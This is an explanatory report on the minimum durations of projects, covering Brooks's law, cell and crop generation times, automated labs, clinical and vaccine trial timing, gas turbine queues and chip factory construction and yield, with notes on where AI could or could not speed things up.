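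Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option in the last row, in which the Air Force builds a second prototype only if the first is poor. This plan is the cheapest in the table and also the slowest, so once it is included, finishing sooner costs more. Every aircraft needs 20 months for the prototype and at least 20 months of further development, so the total cannot fall below 40 months however many prototypes the Air Force builds.

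Nelson thought parallel development made most sense when the technical advance was large, it was very unclear which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. The last condition matters because if each prototype cost $30 million, the second would still save only $12 million later, and the Air Force would pay a net $18 million to finish about seven months sooner.

The effort to build the atomic bomb met the first two conditions. In 1942 the US authorities backed five methods of producing the nuclear material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they carried four into production. In December 1941 they had considered centrifuges one of the best methods, but they cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later because the method had proved unworkable. A programme that had relied on centrifuges alone would have lost most of a year.

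### Why haste can raise costs

In Scherer's model, finishing sooner costs more because the team pays for approaches it turns out not to need. Haste can also make the work less productive, as in the one-year MBA that Dierickx and Cool described. They called this effect "time compression diseconomies" and linked it to investment theory, in which economists often assume that the cost of expanding rises faster than the speed of expansion.

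Suppose a laboratory's know-how grows each year by the square root of what it spends that year. To learn twice as fast, it has to spend four times as much per year. It then reaches the same level of know-how in half the time, but at twice the total cost. The square root is only an illustration, and a different relation would give a different cost.

In this example there is no minimum duration, since a rich enough laboratory could learn as fast as it liked. Rising costs are therefore not evidence that a project is close to its minimum duration, because they may rise only because working faster is expensive.

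Several mechanisms can produce the rising costs. Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018), in *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, simulated three features of how firms build up resources: productivity, cycle time and limits on how much a firm can absorb. A research group reaches the last of these limits, for example, when results arrive faster than its members can make sense of them. More experiments would then add little until the group caught up, although faster analysis could help.

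*The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) provides some evidence of the effect from fertility clinics in the United Kingdom. The clinics that grew fastest improved their success rates more slowly as they gained experience. The slowdown was larger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases, and smaller at clinics that employed someone to coordinate the different specialists. Fast-growing clinics may differ from others in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that growth caused the slower learning. But the role of coordinators suggests that better organisation could prevent some of the harm from growing quickly.

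The best-known example is Brooks's law, which says that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, stated the law in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) and called it an outrageous oversimplification.

Brooks gave three reasons why extra people might not help. New programmers need training, which takes time from the people who already know the project. Someone has to divide the work again, which loses some finished work. And people have to coordinate. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three people form three pairs and ten people form 45. Suppose each pairing takes up 2 percent of both people's time. A team of 25 would then do the work of 13 people who didn't have to coordinate, and a team of 51 would spend all its time coordinating. Real teams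 avoid much of this by splitting into groups with few links between them.

Some work can't be divided at all. Brooks compared debugging to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. A programmer often has to fix one fault before the next one shows up.

Brooks gave the example of a project that three people expect to finish in four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, leaving nine person-months of work and only two months to do it. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two person-months of planned work get done. That leaves five trained people with at least seven person-months of work. With nothing else to do, they would finish about 4.4 months after the start, while the original team would have taken five. Brooks argued that redividing the work and testing it for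 longer would use up the difference. For the larger team to finish no sooner than the smaller one, those two tasks would have to take about three person-months, a third of the work that remained when the new people arrived. That is possible but not certain, and it is less likely when a manager adds people early.

Large studies of software support the weaker claim that output per developer falls as teams grow. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) found this in an analysis of 201 open-source projects with more than 100,000 developers. Changes in how the developers worked together could explain the fall. Some earlier studies had found that larger teams made their members more productive, but Gote and colleagues showed that poor data selection and measurement can produce such results by mistake. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the central analysis on ten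 projects with four different software tools and found the same negative relation with every tool.

A team can produce more in total even when each member produces less. If it doubles in size and each member produces 30 percent less, total output still rises by 40 percent. These studies also did not test what happens when a manager adds people to a project that is already late, which is the situation Brooks described. Copies of an AI system that all start with the same knowledge might need little training, which would reduce one of the three kinds of extra work Brooks identified. They would still have to coordinate, and to fix some faults before they could find others.

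### Projects that could be both faster and cheaper

Scherer recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted in the early 1960s that the quickest way was also the cheapest. Scherer and his co-author Merton Peck had partly allowed for this. On their time-cost curve, cost falls as a project takes longer, but eventually rises again as offices, managers and other overheads add up. A project on the rising part of the curve can save both time and money by speeding up.

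Many real projects, it seems, could have finished sooner without costing more. In *Time Compression (Dis)economies*, Ashton Hawk and Gonçalo Pacheco-de-Almeida studied oil and gas investments around the world between 1997 and 2010. They estimated that more speed would have raised costs for only about 12 percent of the projects, and that finishing a month sooner would have cut a project's cost by $6.3 million on average.

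This result was surprising because *Speed and Tobin's Q*, an earlier paper in the same line of research by Pacheco-de-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung, had stated that accelerating investments generally raises their cost. The later estimates suggest that most firms hadn't yet reached the point where going faster costs more.

If the estimates are right, the time a project normally takes is often far above its floor. A firm that could save money by hurrying still has delays that raise its costs, and it has to pay more for each month saved only after it removes them. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that firms came closer to the efficient speed when they were larger, had more experienced managers and spent more on research. This suggests that skill is part of the explanation, and a very capable AI might supply it. Firms also came closer to the efficient speed in richer and more politically stable countries,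 so some of the delay probably came from outside the firm, where better planning would help less.

The result describes what would happen if a firm went somewhat faster than it did, so it doesn't rule out a floor on construction time. A firm can't keep saving $6.3 million for every further month it cuts. Suppose a plant takes 40 months to build and could not take less than 20. Cutting the first ten months might save money, cutting the next five might cost a great deal, and no budget could cut more than 20.

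Speed is also hard to separate from luck in such data. A project that hits bad ground or loses a supplier will be both late and expensive, even if its managers could have done nothing to hurry it. An estimate that doesn't fully allow for such trouble will make speed look cheaper than it is. The fertility clinics are another reason not to apply the 88 percent everywhere. Building a plant mostly uses methods engineers already know, whereas the clinics were still learning how to improve their work, and research is more like what the clinics were doing.

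Construction data from India support the more limited claim that firms can often choose to go faster. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, measured how long firms and public bodies took to build steel plants, airport terminals, office blocks and other large projects. The median was 2.5 years, but a tenth of the projects took ten years or more. Differences between industries explained only about 30 percent of the variation in build times, and a project ten times as large took only about one and a half times as long.

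Fernandes and Rigato then studied the effect of scarcer credit. From 2015, audits by India's central bank forced some commercial banks to set aside more money against bad loans, and firms that relied on those banks could borrow less. These firms started fewer new projects but finished existing ones faster, especially those that seemed close to completion. For a typical difference in exposure to the shock, the chance that an unfinished project would be completed in a given period rose by 6 percent. This is probably because the firms needed income sooner and a plant earns nothing until it is finished.

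Nothing about the technology had changed, so those projects must have been taking longer than they had to. But hurrying may still have cost money. Fernandes and Rigato assume in their model that each further gain in speed costs more than the last, and that firms normally go slower because the extra speed isn't worth the price. On that view, much of the observed duration is a sensible way to save money, whereas Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida see much of it as waste. Finishing sooner would lower a project's cost only if the extra time is waste.

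Projects can also come to take longer over time. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks energy projects, calculates that the conventional oil and gas fields that started up in 2025 had taken more than fifteen years from discovery, and that developing a field now takes about three times as long as it once did. It lists more complex engineering and regulation, poorer reservoirs and weaker investor confidence among the difficulties facing new projects. Hesitant investors add years in which nothing is built, whereas a poorer reservoir may require more physical work.

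## Minimum durations in biology and clinical trials

Many waits in biology come from growth. Cells have to double, animals have to mature and plants have to set seed before a researcher can take the next step. Researchers have shortened most of these waits, usually by switching to a faster-growing organism or skipping part of the life cycle. They have had less success making the same cells or animals grow faster.

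### Bacteria and human cells

*Escherichia coli*, the bacterium that most molecular biology laboratories use, doubles about every 20 minutes in the best conditions. Ramming, Stukenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Rationally designed chromosome fusion does not prevent rapid growth of Vibrio natriegens*, estimate that it takes about 40 minutes to copy its DNA. The bacterium starts the next copy before finishing the current one, so a finished copy appears every 20 minutes even though each takes 40.

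Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, set a lower limit on the time a cell needs to double, because they must also build the protein parts of new ribosomes. The parts for each ribosome contain about 7,400 amino acids, and a ribosome joins about 21 a second, so it needs about six minutes to make the parts for another. Even *E. coli* optimised for growth remains far from this limit, according to *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate*.

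Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, tried to calculate the minimum doubling time of any cell from physics. Their answer depends on the energy barrier for the cell's chemical reactions. With a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, the minimum is about 480 seconds, close to the fastest observed doubling time of about 600 seconds. With a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts, it is only ten seconds, so the calculation doesn't rule out a cell that doubles much faster than any observed.

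*Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium with more ribosomes than *E. coli*, holds the record for fast growth. *Is faster always better?* (Brückner, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) gives its doubling time as 9.4 to 25.1 minutes. Switching to it could speed up cloning, in which researchers copy a piece of DNA inside living cells. Growing *E. coli* takes up to 90 percent of the experimental time in such routine work, according to *High-cell-density cultivation of Vibrio natriegens in a low-chloride chemically defined medium*.

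Twenty doublings turn one cell into about a million, which takes 6 hours and 40 minutes at 20 minutes per doubling and half as long at 10. A technician who leaves the culture overnight gains nothing from the faster growth, although a robot could use the extra hours. Faster growth also doesn't guarantee more product. *V. natriegens* needs more than twice as much oxygen as *E. coli*, and Brückner and colleagues describe a test in which extra oxygen produced more bacteria but hardly any more of the protein the researchers wanted.

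Human cells divide about once a day, McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, but the time varies by cell type. *CD8 T lymphocytes deploy embryonic cell cycle control mechanisms* (Lewis, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports doubling times of 15 hours in a line of human eye cells, 22.5 hours in mouse fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) and 7.5 hours in mouse T cells, which multiply rapidly to fight infections. The T cells spend less time in the gaps before and after DNA copying, when a cell grows and prepares for the next stage.

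Lewis and colleagues tried to make the fibroblasts divide faster by giving them more of a protein that helps start DNA copying. More of the cells were copying DNA at any moment, but the number of cells fell. *A mathematical theory of the transcription repression (TR) therapy of cancer* argues that about 20 hours is close to the minimum doubling time for mammalian cells in long-term culture, because a cell needs more than 16 hours to make enough RNA copies of its genes. The human cell line that doubles in 15 hours suggests this limit doesn't apply to every cell.

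### Mice and crops

A mouse generation normally takes 10 to 11 weeks: three weeks of pregnancy and seven or eight more until the young males can breed. In *High-Speed Mouse Backcrossing Through the Female Germ Line* (2016), Grove, Eckardt and McLaughlin used hormones to make females ovulate before puberty, which cut most generations to about seven weeks.

Ogonuki, Inoue and colleagues (2009), in *A High-Speed Congenic Strategy Using First-Wave Male Germ Cells*, had already reached generations of 41 to 44 days by a harder method. They took immature sperm cells from males 22 to 25 days old and injected them into eggs. Pregnancy took about 20 days of each generation, and the male's growth took the rest. Usable cells first appear at 17 days, but they are so rare then that fewer than 1 percent of attempts produced offspring. Using younger males could therefore shorten each generation by only a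 few more days.

These generations add up when researchers move an altered gene into a standard strain of mice by repeated crossing. The traditional procedure takes ten generations, or three to four years. Genetic tests that pick out the best animals halve the number of generations, and Ogonuki and colleagues combined those tests with their faster breeding to finish in about half a year. Gene editing can remove many of the crosses. Since 2013 researchers have been able to alter several genes at once in a fertilised mouse egg, as *CRISPR/Cas9‐mediated genome editing* describes. The pregnancy still takes three weeks, and Grove and colleagues note that editing may not be feasible for large mutations.

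Most field crops produce one generation a year, or two to three if breeders grow an extra crop somewhere warm in winter. *Faster, Smarter, Precise* (Mladenov, Šućur and colleagues, 2026) reports that "speed breeding" raises this to four to seven. Breeders grow the plants indoors and make them flower early by giving them long days, about 22 hours of light for crops such as wheat, barley and peas. They then harvest the seed before it is ripe and dry it, so that it germinates without its usual dormant period. Soybeans instead flower faster with short days. Under suitable lamps, they flower about 23 days after sowing and mature within 77.

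Using continuous light to shorten generations further harms the plants, and seed harvested unripe germinates less well. *Rapid generation advancement in soybean* nevertheless reports that better lighting might allow more than seven generations of indoor wheat a year.

Speed breeding shortens only part of the work on a new variety. Crossing plants and breeding stable lines takes three to seven years, testing them in different fields another four or five, and multiplying and registering the seed one to three. Indoor plants can show resistance to some diseases quite reliably, but breeders need a field to judge yield or drought tolerance. In *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs*, speed breeding cuts the time for the first four generations from four years to one, but the full cycle falls only from eight years to five. Mladenov and colleagues cite a wheat programme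 that went from twelve years to seven when breeders also used DNA to predict which plants would do best.

Breeders could replace some later seasons of field testing by testing in more places at once, but only to the extent that the places differ from one another as much as the years do.

### One round in the laboratory

A round of work on a new protein takes three to six weeks, according to *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026). After designing a protein, researchers obtain DNA that codes for it, put the DNA into cells, grow the cells, break them open, purify the protein and measure how well it binds to its target. The table uses illustrative figures to show how a four-week round might divide into working, queueing and growing time.

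| Stage | Hands-on (days) | Queueing and delivery (days) | Growing or reacting (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DNA synthesis | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Cloning and checking | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Growing cells that make the protein | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Purifying and measuring | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 16 | 7 |

Removing every queue would cut this round from 28 days to 12. If robots and AI also made the hands-on work instantaneous, the round would take seven days, a fourfold gain. Any further gain would need faster cells or chemistry, or a method that doesn't use cells.

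Recent automated laboratories have gained most from the first two columns. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes AutoDNA, a system that runs more than 20 instruments for DNA work. When several users shared the laboratory, scheduling work by each instrument's live status tripled throughput. Scheduling can't make a reaction run faster, so the gain came from using the instruments more efficiently.

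*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes experiments that OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed and a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks ran. The experiments aimed to lower the cost of making a protein in reactions that use the contents of broken-up cells rather than living cells. The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months and cut the cost per gram to 40 percent below the best earlier result.

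Each mixture was supposed to react for 20 hours, so six consecutive reactions would take five days. The other months included a lot of work that a larger or better-prepared laboratory could have done sooner. The first round filled 146 plates, each with hundreds of small wells. People prepared and loaded the chemicals, bought new ones that GPT-5 suggested, and improved the procedure between rounds. When the laboratory was busy, the reaction times could drift from the planned 20 hours.

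Cutts and colleagues, working mostly at Google, avoided the time needed to grow cells by choosing a different kind of molecule. Their AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to proteins. The DNA is the finished product, so nobody has to put it into cells. Each round took about ten days, including synthesis and delivery, and tested about 1,000 designs. Over three rounds, the share of new designs that bound to thrombin, a blood-clotting protein, rose from zero to 42 percent. This saves a lot of time when an aptamer will work, but a researcher who needs an antibody still has to take the time to produce one.

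Unexpected faults can take longer to diagnose than any of these steps take. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. Better sensors or a more observant AI might have found the cause sooner, so such delays don't set a minimum duration.

### Why trials take years

A clinical trial has to recruit people, treat them, follow them until enough outcomes occur, and submit the results for review. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) reports that trouble finding and keeping patients often delays trials or ends them early. AI could help by searching medical records for suitable patients. But it could make recruitment harder if it produces treatments for ever narrower groups, because fewer people would qualify for each trial.

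Some treatments take months to give, and doctors may need years of follow-up to see whether patients with chronic diseases, cancer or dementia do better. Tomašev and colleagues write that "AI agents cannot accelerate biological time". Ethics also limits who can take part in trials. Doctors may assign patients to treatments at random only if experts are uncertain which is better, so a company can't test drugs on patients as freely as it can test web page designs.

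Follow-up must last until enough participants have fallen ill and until any benefit or harm has had time to develop in each person. Adding participants shortens only the first of these waits.

### Adding participants

Suppose a vaccine trial needs to see 150 cases of a disease that 1 percent of people catch each year. One person followed for a year adds 0.01 cases on average, so the trial needs 150 / 0.01 = 15,000 person-years of follow-up. With N participants, the wait in years is:

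t = 15,000 / N

A trial of 30,000 people takes six months, and a trial of 300,000 takes about 18 days, assuming that everyone joins on the same day and catches the disease at the same rate. If half the participants get a vaccine that prevents 90 percent of cases, the average rate falls to 0.55 percent a year, and the wait grows to about 11 months with 30,000 people and 33 days with 300,000.

Vaccines also take time to work. Moderna gave its COVID-19 vaccine in two doses four weeks apart, and its main analysis counted only cases that began at least two weeks after the second dose. Together, these waits add six weeks, whatever the size of the trial.

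| Participants | Wait for 150 cases at 1 percent a year | Total from the first dose |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 183 days | 225 days |
| 300,000 | 18 days | 60 days |
| 3,000,000 | 2 days | 44 days |

The first tenfold increase saves 165 days and the second saves 16. Follow-up for late harms can reduce even that gain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked makers of COVID-19 vaccines for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose. With doses four weeks apart, that takes about 88 days from the first dose. In this example, a trial with more than about 120,000 participants would reach its 150 cases before the safety data were ready, so adding more people would not lead to an earlier decision.

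A larger trial would still be better at finding rare harms. If 15,000 people get a vaccine and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could be as high as one in 5,000. With 150,000 vaccinated people, that limit falls to one in 50,000. But detecting a harm that takes a year to appear takes a year of follow-up in either trial.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public in less than a year. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, often cited as the previous record, took about four years.

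| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the published virus genome to a vaccine design | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making and testing the first batch | 13 January–24 February | 42 |
| Preparing for the first volunteer | 24 February–16 March | 21 |
| First volunteer to the start of Phase 3 | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Start of Phase 3 to the first result | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Further analysis and application | 16–30 November | 14 |
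| US review | 30 November–18 December | 18 |
| Total | | 342 |

The two-day design relied on years of earlier research into mRNA and into the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. A vaccine against a new virus from a less familiar family might have taken far longer to design.

Moderna saved time by overlapping stages that companies usually run one after another. It started Phase 2 in late May while researchers were still following the Phase 1 volunteers, and it started Phase 3 before Phase 2 had finished. This exposed more people to the vaccine when less was known about it, but each group still got the usual doses and checks.

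The US government also paid for work that would have been wasted if the vaccine had failed. It committed nearly $1 billion to Moderna's development and testing, and in August it ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. This money did not shorten the trial's biological waits, but it allowed Moderna to build up production during Phase 3, so millions of doses were ready when the FDA authorised the vaccine.

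Recruiting the 30,000 participants took about 12 weeks. Moderna slowed recruitment in September to enrol more people from minority groups. After recruitment, the trial's pace depended on the epidemic. The first analysis had 95 cases, and two weeks later the total had reached 196, above the 151 that Moderna had planned for its final analysis. A surge of infections in the United States brought the result forward.

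With this vaccine and schedule, dosing and developing immunity had to take six weeks. The two months of safety follow-up could have been shorter only if the FDA had accepted less evidence. The 133 days before Phase 3 look more flexible. Six weeks would have been enough to give a small group both doses and watch them for two weeks. If Moderna had taken only that long before Phase 3, and Phase 3 had been large enough to finish in 88 days, the whole process would have taken about seven and a half months instead of eleven, with every other stage in the table unchanged.

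About five of those months would have come after the first volunteer's injection. Doing it in two months, which Amodei suggests would have been enough, would therefore have required both an enormous trial and a regulator willing to accept less safety follow-up.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the disease instead of waiting for chance infections. In March 2020 the ethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed using such trials in place of conventional Phase 3 trials of COVID-19 vaccines. The volunteers would be young and healthy, know the risks, and get good medical care.

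A challenge trial can be very small. Suppose 50 volunteers get the vaccine, 50 get a placebo, and exposure infects half of those without protection. If the vaccine is 90 percent effective, the researchers would expect 25 infections in the placebo group and two or three in the vaccine group. With six weeks for immunity to develop and about three weeks of observation, the trial would give an answer in about nine weeks, while Moderna's Phase 3 trial took 16 weeks to produce its first result. A challenge trial also needs few doses, so it might have started months earlier.

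Researchers would first have had to prepare a safe supply of the virus and find a suitable dose. The British government announced funding for a COVID-19 challenge study in October 2020, and researchers exposed the first volunteers in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. Supporters of challenge trials argue that this work could have started a year earlier, alongside the design of the vaccines. None of the 36 British volunteers, aged 18 to 29, became seriously ill.

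Nobody could have been sure of that in early 2020, when doctors had no reliable treatment for COVID-19 and no one knew its long-term effects. Supporters compared the volunteers to kidney donors, who also accept a risk to help someone else. But surgeons know the risks to kidney donors from decades of records, and in 2020 researchers could not have given volunteers comparable figures.

Protection against mild infection in healthy 25-year-olds also wouldn't have proved protection against severe disease in 80-year-olds, who needed the vaccine most. A hundred volunteers would have been too few to reveal rare harms, so regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people. Collecting those data takes about 88 days under the FDA's requirement.

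A challenge trial and a safety trial could have run at the same time. With the same 18 days for review, authorisation might have come about 106 days after both began, rather than the 144 days it took from the start of Moderna's Phase 3. Saving 38 days would have mattered a great deal, since the world was reporting around 10,000 COVID-19 deaths a day by the end of 2020. The saving would have been larger if both trials had started in the spring.

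The case for challenge trials is stronger for diseases that doctors can cure. In 2016 the FDA approved a cholera vaccine largely on evidence from a challenge trial in which antibiotics were available for volunteers who fell ill.

### Treatments for ageing

The direct way to test whether a treatment lengthens life is to wait and see when people die, because researchers can't induce old age in someone and see the result in three weeks.

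A larger trial can shorten part of this wait. About 2 percent of 70-year-olds die each year, so a trial of 300,000 of them would see about 6,000 deaths in its first year. If a drug immediately cut the death rate by 10 percent, the trial would need about 2,800 deaths to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, so it could finish in about six months.

The benefit of a drug that slows ageing would probably build up gradually. An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. Suppose a drug makes people age 10 percent more slowly. After one year of treatment, they are biologically about five weeks younger than they would have been, and their risk of death is less than 1 percent lower. After ten years, they are one year younger, and their risk is about 8 percent lower.

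Detecting a 1 percent difference in mortality takes about 310,000 deaths, which would mean following more than 15 million 70-year-olds for a year. Detecting an 8 percent difference takes only about 4,500 deaths, roughly the number that occur in a year among 100,000 people aged 80. Waiting ten years for the difference to grow from 1 to 8 percent therefore makes it detectable in a trial of feasible size, while even a very large trial could hardly detect it after one year.

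The repairs that Anissimov hopes for might show results sooner, especially in people who are already old. Some evidence from mice suggests that treatment can work even when it starts late. In 2009, researchers reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice that first received it at 600 days old, well past the middle of their lives. The researchers still had to continue the experiment until the mice died.

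Researchers can count illnesses as well as deaths. TAME, a proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years and record when they developed heart disease, cancer, dementia or other diseases of old age. This would take less time than waiting for most of them to die. A surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test, might shorten the trial further if it reliably predicted a longer life.

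The longest wait would be for a treatment that works only if people start it young. About 0.2 percent of 40-year-olds die each year, and most of the deaths that such a treatment might delay are more than 30 years away.

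## Minimum durations in construction and manufacturing

Builders of power plants and factories have to wait for concrete to harden and furnace linings to dry, but these waits mostly last days or weeks, while large projects take years. Some of the remaining time goes to the work itself, and some, often a large part, goes to waiting for manufacturers to start on orders.

### Gas turbines and transformers

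AI data centres have added to a surge in demand for gas turbines, which drive the generators in many power plants. A large turbine now takes more than five years from order to delivery, according to Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute. That period includes both the wait in the queue and the time to build the turbine. Three orders at the South Korean maker Doosan Enerbility help to separate the two, because all were for the same 380-megawatt class of turbine.

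| Contract signed | Turbines | Planned delivery | Wait for the first turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2 | By the end of 2026 | About 12 months |
| December 2025 | 3 | One in 2027, two in 2028 | 12 to 24 months |
| March 2026 | 7 | One a month from May 2029 | 38 months |

Asia Business Daily reported the first contract on 13 October 2025. Almost exactly a year later, Doosan finished a turbine for the US company SpaceXAI and held a shipping ceremony, according to Seoul Shinmun's *두산에너빌리티, 스페이스XAI 수출 가스터빈 출하…북미시장 공략 속도* (2026). The dates for the later orders come from Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Order for Three Gas Turbines* and *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Gas Turbine Export to US*.

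A turbine of the same class should take about as long to build in 2029 as in 2026. The extra 26 months in the March order are therefore probably time in the queue, which would be about two-thirds of the wait. Doosan's order book also suggests a long queue. The journalist 김 (2026) reports in *가스터빈 주문 밀려드는데…두산, 연 12기로 충분할까* that the company's total orders doubled to 24 turbines in the first half of 2026, which is two years of work at 12 a year.

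The comparison isn't perfect. Doosan may have started some parts before it signed the first contract, in which case a turbine takes longer than 12 months to build. The March customer was still building its data centre and may not have wanted turbines any sooner.

A manufacturer's queue, in years, is roughly its backlog divided by its yearly output. The US maker GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts (GW) of turbines under contract in mid-2026 and was taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). It shipped 3 GW that quarter and signed 20 GW of new agreements (Jaffe, 2026). At 3 GW a quarter, the backlog would take almost ten years to clear. Delivering it all by the end of 2031 would take about 21 GW a year, so the promised dates depend on a large rise in output. GE Vernova expects the backlog to grow to at least 130 GW by the end of 2026,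 according to *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026).

New capacity will remove some of this queue. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* forecasts that the industry's yearly capacity will rise by 35 GW to 102 GW by 2030, mostly through larger plants at the three biggest makers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. Those three have a combined backlog of about 220 GW, on Jaffe's figures. That is five years of work at their present capacity of about 44 GW a year, and would be about three years at the capacity planned for 2030. But customers ordered 100 GW in 2025, when the industry could build only about 67 GW, so the backlog will probably grow before the new capacity is ready.

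Adding capacity takes time too. Turbomachinery Magazine (2025) explains that manufacturers have shut many of their old plants, and that new ones need sites, permits, trained workers and machinery that is slow to arrive. BloombergNEF finds that the tightest limits are now in the supply of parts needed for final assembly, such as large forgings and single-crystal turbine blades. Part of a buyer's wait is therefore the time it takes to build factories. Fear of a glut also slows expansion, because earlier turbine booms ended in plant closures and bankruptcies.

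Buyers have found several ways to wait less. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy's customers are willing to pay more for faster delivery, which moves one buyer ahead of another in the queue. Buying from a maker with free capacity does more to increase total supply. Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* reports that the Italian company Ansaldo Energia announced an order for eight smaller turbines in July 2026 and plans its first deliveries for 2027. Other buyers use different machines. SemiAnalysis describes AI companies that build their own gas plants on site to avoid waiting for the grid, and lists Wärtsilä, historically a maker of ship engines, among the new suppliers.

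Large transformers, which change the voltage between a power plant and the grid, have an even larger gap between lead time and build time. The trade site Clean Power Press gives lead times of 24 to 36 months, but fabrication takes only about three months. The rest includes designing each transformer individually and obtaining special steel, as well as waiting in a queue. Clean Power Press also puts the lead time for large gas turbines at 18 to 24 months before 2022 and 48 to 60 months now, so at least half of today's wait has been added since 2022.

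### A chip factory

A factory that makes the most advanced computer chips usually takes two to four years to build and costs $10 billion to $25 billion. Its machines print and etch circuits on silicon discs called wafers, in rooms with almost no dust. Printing the smallest features requires lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

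| Stage | Typical duration | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Building and clean room | 1.5 to 2 years | Ordering and assembling machines, training staff |
| Lithography machine, order to delivery | 12 to 18 months | Construction |
| Assembling and installing that machine | 7 to 9 months | Assembly can overlap with construction, but installation needs a finished clean room |
| Processing one wafer | About 3 months | Work on thousands of other wafers |
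| Raising the yield of a new process | 1 to 2 years | Construction, if another factory can already run the process |

Overlapping these stages saves a lot of time. A factory might need 20 months for the building, 15 for delivery of the machines, 4 for installation, 3 for the first wafers and 18 for improving the yield. Done one after another, these stages take five years. If the company orders the machines early and improves the process elsewhere, the critical path is only the building, installation and first wafers, which take 27 months.

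The chipmaker TSMC has come close to the minimum time for building a chip factory. It broke ground on Fab 18 in Taiwan in January 2018 and began volume production in the second quarter of 2020, using a process it had developed at another site. Its first Arizona factory took about three and a half years, from April 2021 to late 2024, although TSMC already ran that factory's process in Taiwan. The physics of chip-making can't explain the extra year or so. TSMC had fewer experienced builders and suppliers in Arizona and had to work under unfamiliar rules.

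The three months that a wafer spends in the factory also include a lot of queueing, because wafers wait between machines. For a single machine, with jobs that arrive at random and take varying times, the average time from arrival to completion is:

T = P / (1 − u)

Here P is the average processing time and u is the fraction of time the machine is busy. If the machine is busy half the time, a job takes twice its processing time. At 80 percent it takes five times its processing time, and at 90 percent ten times. Real factories schedule work carefully and do much better, but they face the same trade-off between busy machines and short waits. A chipmaker can send a few urgent wafers through in roughly half the usual time by putting them first in every queue. To do this for all wafers, it would have to leave more machines idle.

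### Learning to make chips that work

Yield is the share of chips that work. A simple model assumes that defects fall at random on the wafer and that one defect ruins a chip:

Y = e^(−AD)

A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. If a new process has 0.8 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 45 percent for a chip of one square centimetre but only 0.2 percent for a chip of eight, the size of some AI chips. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yields rise to 90 and 45 percent. Chipmakers can often sell a large chip with its faulty parts switched off, so real losses are smaller. Even so, a new process is usually good enough for phone chips well before it is good enough for large AI chips.

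To find the causes of defects, engineers process wafers, inspect them, change the settings and process more. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when the factory is running at full volume. No simulation yet predicts all these interactions. Engineers can test part of the sequence in days or weeks, but they need complete wafers to see how all the steps work together.

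For example, if each round halves the defects, going from 0.8 to 0.1 takes three rounds. At three months of processing and one month of analysis per round, the work takes a year. An AI that did the analysis instantly would save three months. Giving the test wafers priority so that processing took half as long would save four and a half months. An AI that found more causes in each round might need only two rounds, which would save four months.

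### How much AI could speed up chip-making

According to a sceptical estimate from inside the chip industry, an AI that did all desk work at ten times human speed, together with capable humanoid robots, would raise growth in total chip output from 7 percent a year to between 8.4 and 9.1 percent over the next two to three years. For the most advanced chips, growth would rise from 14 percent to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent. The gains are small, on this view, because lithography machines and wafers would still take months, ASML's suppliers can't expand quickly, and chip factories are already so automated that robots would add little.

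Most of this is convincing over two or three years. If a new factory needs at least 27 months, one that a company starts today will produce almost nothing in that period. But the estimate allows for little improvement in how companies use existing factories. Raising the yield of advanced chips from 70 to 85 percent would produce 21 percent more working chips from the same wafers. Spread over three years, that alone would raise annual growth from 14 to about 21 percent. Factories with older processes often have high yields already and would gain much less.

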